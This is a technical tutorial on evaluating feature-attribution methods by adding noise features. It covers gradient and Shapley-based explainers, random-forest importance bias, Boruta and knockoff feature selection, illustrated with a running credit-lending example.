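The second test also measures how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the lender's retrained formula includes 4 × the random number, and the random numbers in training came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The term typically adds or subtracts about 3 points. If the tester explains the prediction for a borrower whose random number is 50, the term adds 200 points, so the noise's correct score is 200. A decision tree that had split the same column at 0.3 would treat 50 exactly like 0.5. Even an attribution method that made no mistakes would therefore give the noise a huge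 score in the formula and a small one in the tree.

Tests on prompts are usually of this second kind, because researchers don't normally retrain a large language model just to add one sentence. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* makes its noise less conspicuous by keeping it about as long as the other parts of the prompt. It also discards every case in which the noise changes the output, which helps by removing the cases where the model reacted to something unfamiliar.

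### The noise in the main studies

The closest match to a real column is a shuffled copy of it. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) uses such copies to judge which columns matter in a random forest. An older method called Boruta shuffles each column separately, which keeps its values but destroys its correlations with other columns. ShadowVIMP shuffles whole rows, so the copies are correlated with one another just as the originals are. These correlations can affect importance scores even when no column predicts the label. Müller and colleagues describe a simulation with 12 useless columns in which the forest's importance scores for the four strongly correlated ones were slightly too high.

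Most noise tests use cruder noise:

| Study | Noise | Match with the real features |
|---|---|---|
| Antwarg and colleagues | Uniform within the replaced column's range | Same range, different shape |
| Duval and Malliaros | Random values, mostly zero | About as sparse as the real words |
| Li and colleagues, ACM graph | Random zeros and ones | Same two values, probably far more ones |
| Li and colleagues, MAG graph | Uniform between −1 and 1 | None intended |
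| Claborne and colleagues | Normal | Means and variances taken from real metabolites |
| Shi and colleagues, formulas | Normal | Same distribution |
| Shi and colleagues, images | Gaussian pixels or photographs of flowers | Different from the pictures to be classified |
| Müller and colleagues | Shuffled rows of the real table | Same values and correlations |

Noise with the same mean and variance as a real feature can still be distributed very differently. For example, a column that is 1 in 5% of the rows and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Normal noise matched to those two values would be negative in 41% of the rows, and nearly every row would have a unique value instead of a 0 or 1.

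### ChaosMining

Shi and colleagues varied the noise but kept the task the same. Their benchmark, ChaosMining, covers tables, images and sound. It compares input gradients, Integrated Gradients, feature ablation and DeepLift. DeepLift measures how a network's internal activity differs from its activity at a baseline and passes the differences back to the inputs. The baseline is always zero.

By default, each table has 10,000 rows and 100 noise columns alongside the one to ten columns that determine the target. The score is functional precision, the overlap between the top-ranked columns and those that determine the target. Random choice would score 1% with one such column and 9% with ten. Of the four methods, input gradients did best. All four improved when the network predicted better, for example because it had more data or fewer noise columns. Wider networks predicted worse, and the researchers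 suspect that the extra units memorised noise.

Because the formulas were known, each method's correct scores could also be calculated. This comparison gave a different ranking. Integrated Gradients came closest to its correct scores, followed by ablation and then gradients.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Let the target be $x^2$, and suppose the network has learned $x^2 + 0.01r$, where $r$ is noise. At $x = 0.05$ and $r = 1$, the gradient is 0.1 for $x$ and 0.01 for $r$, so the real feature ranks first. Integrated Gradients gives 0.0025 for $x$ and 0.01 for $r$, so the noise ranks first. This second ranking is correct, because moving from the baseline to this input changes the output more through $r$ than through $x$, but functional precision counts it as a mistake.

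For images, the researchers used CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They pasted each 32 × 32 pixel picture onto a 224 × 224 background of Gaussian noise or flowers. They then drew the smallest rectangle around each method's top 1,024 pixels and divided its overlap with the small picture by the total area the two covered. Randomly chosen pixels would be spread over the whole image and score about 0.02.

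Averaged over the four convolutional networks that learned the task, the results were:

| | Noise, center | Flowers, center | Noise, random position | Flowers, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.8% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 81.6% |
| Input gradients | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| DeepLift | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Feature ablation | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

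Flowers were easier than random Gaussian noise, which is surprising because a flower has edges and textures that a network could confuse with an object, and the noise does not.

Part of the difference may come from the rectangle's sensitivity to stray pixels. If 1,023 of the 1,024 pixels lie inside a centered picture and the last one is in a corner of the image, the score drops to 0.06. Integrated Gradients multiplies slopes by the distance from zero, and among 49,000 Gaussian background pixels the most extreme values are more than four standard deviations away. A few such pixels could lower the score sharply. This would fit the table, where flowers helped DeepLift and Integrated Gradients much more than they helped plain gradients.

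The rectangle also affects ablation, which covered the image one 32 × 32 patch at a time. A centered picture fills exactly one patch, but a picture at a random position usually overlaps four. Even if ablation always picked the patch with the largest overlap, it would average only about 0.41. Its 0.40 on flowers is therefore close to the best it could do, and its low rank at random positions is weak evidence of how good the method is.

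The two backgrounds probably differ in brightness and contrast as well as structure. Shuffling the pixels within each flower photograph would test whether the structure matters, because it would remove the structure and keep the pixel values.

Flowers were not easier for every network. When the position was random, the accuracy of two vision transformers fell with flowers, from 24.5% to 22.6% and from 17.1% to 13.9%.

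The link between accuracy and attribution quality is clearest at the extremes. Every method scored about 0.02 or less on the two networks that never learned the task. The link is weaker among networks that did learn it. With noise backgrounds and centered pictures, ResNet50 was more accurate than GoogLeNet (83% against 79%), but gradients scored lower on it (0.66 against 0.70). Switching the backgrounds from noise to flowers raised one transformer's accuracy only from 48% to 53%, but raised the gradients' score from 0.09 to 0.67.

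In the sound experiment, each recording had ten channels, one with a spoken command and nine with either Gaussian noise or animal sounds from a rainforest. A random method would score 0.1. Gradients scored highest for all four kinds of network and both kinds of noise, from 0.46 to 0.81, and Integrated Gradients scored lowest every time, from 0.14 to 0.44. Three of the four networks were more accurate with animal sounds than with Gaussian noise. The fourth, a simple recurrent network, was 67% accurate with Gaussian noise and 63% with animal sounds.

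Loudness may explain why Integrated Gradients did so badly. The researchers scaled every channel to run from −1 to 1, which leaves Gaussian noise with an average size of about 0.2. Speech has pauses and quiet stretches, so it might average only 0.05. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input's distance from silence, so a noise channel would then get about four times the attribution of a speech channel with the same gradients.

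### Units and baselines

The same problem arises in tables. If a tester multiplies a noise column by $c$ and the model divides its weight by $c$, all predictions stay the same:

$$w\,r = \frac{w}{c}\,(c\,r)$$

The gradient falls from $w$ to $w/c$, but Integrated Gradients still gives $\frac{w}{c}(cr - cr') = w(r - r')$ if the tester rescales the baseline too. Adding a constant to the column leaves the gradient unchanged but can change the distance from the baseline.

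Here are three versions of borrower A's random number, all of which give A 136.24 points:

| Value | Term in the formula | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, average baseline | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 4*r* | 4 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 310 | 0.004*r* | 0.004 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 100.31 | 4*r* − 400 | 4 | 1.24 | 401.24 |

The noise ranks above income, debt and age by gradient in the first row and below all three in the second. With a zero baseline, the third version scores more than three times income's 120. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compares common baselines on real tables and finds that the choice can greatly change attribution quality. Katakam avoided both problems by standardising every column (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) and using the training average as the baseline.

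A real neural network won't compensate exactly for a change in a column's scale, because scale also affects training. In plain gradient descent, multiplying a column by $c$ makes the first step in its weight $c$ times as large, and each unit of weight changes the output $c$ times as much. The first step therefore changes the output $c^2$ times as much through that column. For noise with a standard deviation of 10, that change is 100 times as large as for noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the network may memorise more of the larger noise.

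Random forests don't have this problem, since a tree's splits depend only on the order of a column's values. But they are sensitive to how many distinct values a column has.

### Columns with many distinct values

To choose a split, a tree tries the possible cutpoints of each candidate column and keeps the one that best separates the classes. A column with two values has one cutpoint. A column with $k$ unordered categories can be divided into two groups in $2^{k-1} - 1$ ways, which is 7 for four categories, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. With so many possible splits, one is likely to separate the classes well by chance.

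In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) demonstrated the effect with 120 rows and five columns, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When each label was set by a coin toss, the forests still split more often on columns with many categories. The Gini importance, which adds up how much a column's splits help separate the classes in the training data, was even more strongly biased.

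The researchers then made the label depend on the two-category column, with probabilities of 30% and 70%, but Gini importance still failed to single it out.

Permutation importance, the loss of accuracy after shuffling a column, did better. It averaged about zero for the useless columns, but it varied more from run to run for those with many categories, so one of them could come first by luck. With a weaker signal (40% and 60%), it ranked the real column first in only 41% of 1,000 simulations, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

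Strobl and colleagues found that the way forests sample their data was a second cause. Each tree normally trains on a random sample that repeats some rows, which exaggerates chance patterns. They fixed this with a forest that samples each row at most once per tree and picks columns with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories. This raised the success rate from 41% to 73%. When the signal was stronger, it also cut the error rate from 40% to 34%, with 30% the lowest possible. The ordinary forest's use of the noise had evidently made its predictions worse.

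SHAP has a milder form of the same bias. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, traced it to the use of each tree's own training rows. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, repeated the five-column simulation and found that SHAP inflated the many-valued columns, though less than the Gini importance did. In a forest trained on the Titanic data, passenger ID got the second-largest SHAP score for one passenger, ahead of ticket class. Shuffling the IDs barely changed the spread of their scores, which suggests that the IDs carried no information.

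The 2023 paper proposes a correction called shrunk SHAP:

1. Split the data in two and train a forest on each part.
2. Explain the same rows with both forests, so that one has trained on those rows and the other has not.
3. For each feature, fit a line that predicts the second forest's scores from the first's, and multiply the first forest's scores by the slope.
4. Rescale each explanation so that its scores still add up to the right total.

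The two forests tend to give similar scores to a real feature but different scores to a noise feature, because they have fitted different chance patterns. In one simulation, the line explained 91% of the variation in scores for the real feature and at most 5% for each of the four noise features.

Other methods correct the Gini importance. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, 2019) proves that the expected bias is larger in deep trees than in shallow ones, and recalculates the importance on rows that each tree did not train on. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker) also uses data outside the training sample. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a version that is not biased by a feature's number of categories and takes almost no longer to compute than the original.

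The evidence for shrunk SHAP has weakened since 2023. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of Loecher's experiments. The dataset has 2,000 rows and 50 columns, each with between 2 and 51 distinct values, and five of the first ten columns affect the label. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen column that affects the label ranks above a randomly chosen noise column, so 0.5 is chance.

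| Importance measure | Loecher, 2023 | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Shrunk SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| SHAP on rows left out of each tree | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Cautious SHAP | – | 0.83 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 | – |
| Gini importance | 0.10 | – |

The 2026 paper proposes Cautious SHAP, which calculates how far each score could move if two extra rows with unknown labels landed anywhere in a tree, then keeps the possible value closest to zero. If three of the four rows in a final group are positive, two more rows could move the group's value from 0.75 to anywhere between 0.50 and 0.83. If 30 of 40 rows are positive, the range is only 0.71 to 0.76. The method therefore penalises features whose scores depend on small groups, where trees memorise noise.

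Tree depth probably explains why shrinking lost its lead. Loecher let trees grow until a final group could contain a single row. Zhu and colleagues required at least five rows per group in their other experiments, and if they did so here too, their forests had less noise to correct. The rise in ordinary SHAP from 0.66 to 0.82 fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues also ran only five repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100, so gaps of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

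The underlying bias still matters in practice. NeuroData's *Oblique Random Forests*, a software library's documentation, warns users that impurity-based importances favor columns with many unique values. Müller and colleagues found that a common shortcut can even bias permutation importance upward on average. In this shortcut, the software uses all the data to sort a column's categories by their relation to the label once, before growing any trees. This carries chance patterns into the rows that should serve as an independent check.

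Loecher points out that a high score for the passenger ID still correctly explains the forest, because the forest does split on it. With shrunk SHAP, the lender could therefore miss that its model depends on a customer number.

### Running the test with two kinds of noise

A tester should run the test once with matched noise and once with shifted noise, using the same number of noise columns each time, and report both results. The simplest matched noise is a shuffled copy of each real column. If the columns are correlated, the tester should shuffle whole rows together. Each copy has the same units and number of distinct values as its original, so neither property can explain a difference between their scores. Müller and colleagues rely on this when they compare each column with its own copies.

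For the shifted version, changing one property at a time helps. In separate tests, the lender could multiply the shuffled incomes by 1,000, add a constant to them, and replace a shuffled yes-or-no column with random decimals. If only the multiplication raises the noise's score, units are the likely cause, and standardising the columns may solve the problem. If only the random decimals raise it, and the model is a forest, the number of distinct values is the first thing to check.

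If matched noise gets 4% of the attribution and shifted noise gets 20%, averaging them to 12% would hide the difference. The 4% is the better guide to useless columns that resemble the lender's real ones, while the 20% shows what could happen if someone adds a customer number or a column in unusual units.

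## When an explanation changes, is the method or the model at fault?

When a tester adds noise features and retrains the model, the explanation may change for reasons other than the added features. The new model usually starts from different random weights, and the explainer may draw new random samples. Either can change the scores by itself.

### What can change the scores

One possible cause is sampling error. LIME and Kernel SHAP can give different scores on every run, even for the same model and borrower.

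Training is also random, so two networks trained on the same table from different starting weights may predict equally well but weight the columns differently. In the virus data, Claborne and colleagues found molecules that ranked near the bottom in most training runs but occasionally near the top.

The model may also have learned to use the noise, in which case the noise should get a score.

Adding noise columns can change how a model uses the real ones. A random forest commonly considers about the square root of the number of columns at each split, which is about four for 20 real columns. Adding 20 noise columns raises this to about six, of which only three are real on average. The strongest real column is then a candidate at 15% of splits instead of 20%, so weaker real columns are chosen more often than before. At about 1% of splits, all the candidates are noise.

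Of the four cases, only sampling error is the explanation method's fault. In the other three, the model itself is different, so an accurate explanation has to change too.

### Finding the cause

The checks below start with the cheapest.

1. Run the explainer again on the same model with a new random seed. Any difference is sampling error, and the tester can't detect effects much smaller than this without more samples.

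2. Train several models without noise, each from a new seed, and compare their explanations with one another. This gives a baseline of change. It includes sampling error, so the tester shouldn't add the two together. Ten models give 45 pairs, enough to show the range as well as the average. The tester should also train several models with noise, because a single one may be unusual.

3. Shuffle the noise columns among the borrowers, leave everything else alone, and record how far the model's outputs move. The tester should look at outputs and not just accuracy. This is more direct evidence than the attention weights that Duval and Malliaros checked.

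4. Explain the same cases with a method that gives exactly zero to features the model ignores, such as permutation sampling. If the noise still gets a score, the model responds to it somewhere.

Steps 3 and 4 can give conflicting results because marginal Shapley values also depend on the model's outputs for artificial mixtures of borrowers, such as A's income with B's debt. The noise may have no effect on the output for any real borrower but change it for some of these mixtures. Repeating the shuffle on the mixtures would show whether this has happened.

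If the real features' scores have changed by more than the baseline and the model doesn't use the noise, the most likely cause is that the model now relies on the real features in different proportions. The tester can confirm this by shuffling a real column, such as income, and comparing how much the outputs change in the models trained with and without noise. If the outputs change less in the models trained with noise, those models rely less on income.

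### An invented example

Suppose a lender has a neural network with 20 real columns, adds 20 noise columns and retrains. All the numbers here are invented. The lender explains 200 borrowers with Kernel SHAP, and for each borrower adds up the absolute changes in the 20 real scores. The average is 12 points. The noise columns get 3.6 points between them, ignoring signs. The lender then runs the checks:

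| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP twice on the same network | Real scores change by 4.5 points |
| Networks trained without noise from different seeds | Real scores change by 11 points on average (range 9 to 13) |
| Shuffling all the noise columns | Output moves by 0.5 points |
| Permutation sampling on the network trained with noise | Noise gets 1.6 points |

The 12-point change is within the range that new seeds produce without any noise features, so the lender has no evidence that the noise affected the real features' scores. The noise could still have had a small effect, which would be easier to detect by comparing the average scores from ten networks trained with the noise features and ten trained without them.

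The noise has a different diagnosis. Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling estimate the same Shapley values, so their scores are directly comparable. The noise got 3.6 points from one and 1.6 from the other, which suggests that more than half of the first figure was sampling error. The remaining 1.6 points describe something the network really does. (The output moves by only 0.5 points because the effects of 20 separate columns partly cancel.)

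If permutation sampling had also attributed 3.6 points to the noise, and shuffling the noise had changed the network's output by a similar amount, the network would have been at fault and the lender would have had no reason to replace Kernel SHAP.

### How far a changed model can move the scores

Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how much an explanation can change when the model changes. It applies to removal-based methods, which score features by comparing or averaging the model's outputs with some features removed. For two models $f$ and $f'$ with the same $d$ inputs,

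$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x) \rVert_2 \;\le\; h \cdot \max_z \lvert f(z) - f'(z) \rvert$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all $d$ scores. The factor $h$ is $2\sqrt{d}$ for Shapley values and feature ablation, and $\sqrt{d}$ for RISE, which averages the outputs over all the groups that include a feature. For LIME, $h$ depends on the settings.

The proof starts with a single feature. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the feature's Shapley value changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. With $d$ features, the combined change is then at most $\sqrt{d \cdot 4\varepsilon^2} = 2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. RISE doesn't subtract one output from another, so each of its scores changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and the combined change is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$.

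The theorem requires both models to have the same inputs, but a noise test adds inputs to one of them. For Shapley values, the tester can solve this by wrapping the original model so that it accepts the noise features and ignores them.

The lender's retrained formula adds the term 4 × the random number to the original. If the random number can be anything from −3 to 3, the two formulas' outputs differ by up to 12 points. With four columns ($h = 4$), the combined change in the scores can be at most 4 × 12 = 48. The actual change for borrower A is 1.24, all of it in the noise column's score. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative.

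We can tighten the bound by using only the inputs that matter for borrower A. If the explainer fills in missing values from the four borrowers in the table, the random number furthest from zero is −1.12. The outputs then differ by at most 4.48, and the bound falls to 17.9, still 14 times the actual change.

If a tester computes Shapley values exactly and they change a lot, the two models must differ a lot on some input. A change larger than the bound must come from sampling error or a bug. The bound is usually too loose to detect either, so the reruns in step 1 are more useful.

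Where the models differ also matters. The maximum covers every possible input for marginal Shapley values, but only realistic inputs for conditional ones. Two models can therefore agree on every real borrower and still have very different marginal scores, as in the example of income listed in both dollars and euros. So similar predictions with different marginal scores don't show that the explainer is faulty. If two models agree on every real borrower but their conditional scores differ, the cause is estimation error.

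Lin and colleagues compared two logistic regressions on data whose first two features were identical. One model had coefficients of 5 and 0 for these features, and the other had 0 and 5. The two models' conditional scores were nearly the same, but their marginal scores could differ widely. The gap between the conditional and marginal approaches shrank when the researchers made the features less correlated.

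The theorem doesn't imply that the scores must change when the model does, and some methods' scores change surprisingly little. Lin and colleagues took a network that predicts wine quality and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer. Once all the weights were random, the removal-based scores were almost uncorrelated with the original ones, but the scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still had a correlation of around 0.5. Both methods multiply by the input values, which stayed the same, so an explanation can stay stable because of the method even when the model has changed.

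### When the model is uncertain

Mikriukov and colleagues found that how much attribution goes to noise depends on how uncertain the model is about the case. They added Gaussian noise columns to real tables and retrained the models. The random forests got up to ten noise columns for each real one, and the logistic regressions up to three. For the wine data, which has 11 real columns, the random forests got up to 110 noise columns.

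For the forests, they measured uncertainty by how much the trees disagreed. The uncertainty is zero if every tree gives a wine a 70% chance of being good, and higher if half the trees give it 90% and half give it 50%, even though the average is the same. For logistic regression, they compared 20 models trained on resampled data. They used SHAP to explain 50 cases with low uncertainty, 50 with high uncertainty and 50 chosen at random.

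Attribution stayed mostly on the real features in the low-uncertainty cases but shifted substantially toward the noise features in the high-uncertainty cases. The random cases fell in between. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions are unfaithful as well as unstable.

But the drift in the forests probably comes from the models rather than from SHAP. For trees, the researchers used a version of SHAP that calculates scores without random sampling and gives zero to any column a tree never splits on. They applied the same method to the same forest in all three groups, so the differences most likely come from how the forest processes the cases. A tree stops splitting a branch once all the wines in it belong to one class. A clearly good wine may reach that point after a few splits on real features, while a borderline wine passes through many more splits. With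 110 noise columns available, some of those splits will use noise. Different trees will pick different noise columns, which would also make their predictions differ. On this account, the noise causes some of the uncertainty, and SHAP correctly attributes that part to the noise columns.

Measuring noise as a share of the total attribution may also exaggerate the drift. If the real features contribute 40 points and the noise contributes 5, the noise has 11% of the attribution. For a case close to the average, the real features might contribute only 5 points, and the same 5 points of noise would be 50%.

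To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced up to five of the highest-scoring features with their medians. The predictions changed much more in the low-uncertainty cases, which they take as a sign that SHAP had found the features that mattered. However, they measured the change in log-odds, and a confident prediction can drop much further on that scale. Going from 98% to 50% is a change of 3.9, while going from 55% to 50% is a change of 0.2. An uncertain prediction would therefore change less even if its explanation were perfect.

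Mikriukov and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide which predictions to explain. They changed the input values slightly and used Kendall's tau to measure how similar the feature rankings were before and after. Skipping the more uncertain half of the predictions raised the average tau for SHAP on random forests from 0.74 to 0.78 for wine, from 0.82 to 0.94 for dry beans and from 0.88 to 0.97 for rice. But for LIME on a neural network trained on the wine data, tau fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

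A lender couldn't use this option for rejected applicants, because it owes them reasons even when the model is uncertain. It could still report the noise's share of the attribution separately for certain and uncertain cases. If the noise receives 2% for certain cases and 30% for uncertain ones, the lender can then shuffle the noise values for the uncertain borrowers alone. If the model's outputs for them change, the lender should work on the model, perhaps by using shallower trees or fewer columns.

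### Boruta: the best noise score as a threshold

Some methods use the noise's score as a baseline instead of treating it as an error. If a column of shuffled numbers scores 3 points, a real column's score of 2 doesn't show that the column matters. This holds whether the 3 points came from sampling error or from a model that memorised the noise, as long as the same problems affect the real columns.

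Boruta, which Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, built around random forests, works as follows:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every column. These copies are called shadow features.
2. Train a forest on the real and shadow columns together and calculate each column's importance. Boruta uses the loss of accuracy after shuffling the column, averaged over the trees and divided by its standard deviation.
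3. Find the shadow with the highest importance. Every real column that beats it gets a hit.
4. Reshuffle the shadows, train a new forest and repeat. Confirm a column once it has significantly more hits than half the number of runs. Reject it and drop it from the table once it has significantly fewer.
5. Stop when every column has a verdict or the runs reach a set limit. Any columns left over are "tentative".

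*Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) describes the test in step 4 as a binomial test with a correction for the number of columns. With three columns and a 5% level, a column needs at least 16 hits in 20 runs to be confirmed. If each run were a fair coin flip, 16 or more hits would occur only 0.6% of the time, while 15 or more would occur 2.1% of the time, which is too often to pass the corrected test.

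A single random forest would not be reliable. On an ozone dataset, one of the columns that Boruta rejected had a higher importance score than the best shadow feature in an eighth of the runs.

Kursa and Rudnicki also tried Boruta on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 20 relevant columns and 480 columns of noise. It confirmed 20 columns and rejected the rest. In ten further splits of the data, forests trained on the confirmed columns misclassified about 10% of the test cases, compared with 29% for forests trained on all 500. The importance of the relevant columns also rose as Boruta removed the noise. Here the noise had lowered their importance by making the forest less accurate.

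Boruta is a heuristic, as its developers say, and it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Reshuffling averages out chance variation in the shadows and the forests, but the real columns keep the same values in every run, so a useless column that happens to match the label in this sample can keep outscoring the shadows. If every real column is useless and the forests are so large that only the columns' values affect the scores, the highest-scoring real column has about an even chance of outscoring the best shadow in most runs.

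Kursa and Rudnicki (2011), in *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, tested Boruta on tables with ten relevant columns and enough columns of uniform noise to bring the total to between 125 and 4,000. For 20 of the 30 table sizes, Boruta found all ten relevant columns in every repeat. Its best average F-score was 0.93, which means it also selected one or two noise columns if it found all ten relevant ones.

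Researchers still use the idea, including with models other than random forests. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) notes that Boruta now accepts any classifier that outputs importances. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) uses a variant that shuffles whole blocks of related columns to find which ones help classify researchers.

### Knockoffs: a limit on false discoveries

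Comparing columns with their shuffled copies can mislead when the real columns are correlated. Suppose age is correlated with income but adds no information about repayment once we know income. A model may still give age some of the credit that belongs to income. A shuffled copy of age is unrelated to income, so it can't pick up credit this way, and age will tend to get more credit than its copy. Shuffling whole rows together doesn't help, because it preserves the correlations among the copies but not those between copies and originals.

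In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) compared shuffled copies of the columns with their own kind of copy, called knockoffs. They simulated 300 rows and 100 columns, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of columns, and 30 of the columns affected the outcome. They aimed for a false discovery rate of at most 20%, which means that on average no more than a fifth of the selected columns should have no effect on the outcome. The rate was 45.6% with shuffled copies and 12.3% with knockoffs.

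Those figures are for shuffled copies in the knockoff procedure, not for Boruta. Boruta is also meant to find every column that would be useful if some of the others were missing, whereas knockoffs are meant to find columns that add information when all the others are known. Confirming age would therefore be correct by Boruta's standard.

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, extended the method from linear models to any relationship between the features and the label. It has four steps:

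1. Make a knockoff of each column without looking at the labels. Swapping any column with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. If age and income have a correlation of 0.4, age's knockoff must also have a correlation of 0.4 with income. It should resemble age itself as little as possible, or the model won't be able to tell them apart. If the columns are independent, fresh draws from the same distributions are enough.

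2. Train a model on the columns and knockoffs together, and calculate an importance $Z_j$ for each column and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff. Almost any measure of importance will do if it treats the two alike.

3. Subtract: $W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j$. For a useless column, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of columns at or below $-t$ is therefore a cautious estimate of how many useless ones are at or above $t$.

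4. For a target rate $q$, find the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and select every column with $W_j \ge t$.

For example, let ten columns have differences of 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, −2, 1.5, −1 and 0.5, and let $q$ be 20%. At $t = 3$, six columns are at or above 3 and none is at or below −3, so the ratio is (1 + 0)/6, or 17%. At $t = 2$, the column at −2 raises the ratio to (1 + 1)/6, or 33%. The ratio stays above 20% at every lower threshold, so the method selects the first six columns.

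Candès and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ for any number of rows. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) stresses that the guarantee depends entirely on knowing the joint distribution of the features. In practice, testers usually have to estimate that distribution, and *Derandomized Truncated D-vine Copula Knockoffs with e-values* (2024) cites theoretical work showing that slight errors in the estimate do little harm.

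The lender in the original example couldn't use knockoffs. With three columns, the ratio can never be lower than 1/3, so the method can't select any columns at a target of 20%. That target requires at least five selected columns, and a target of 10% requires at least ten.

With a larger table, the lender could use Boruta or knockoffs to choose columns for its next model. Neither method can show what the current model does. For example, both would probably reject a random customer number, even if the current model has memorised it.
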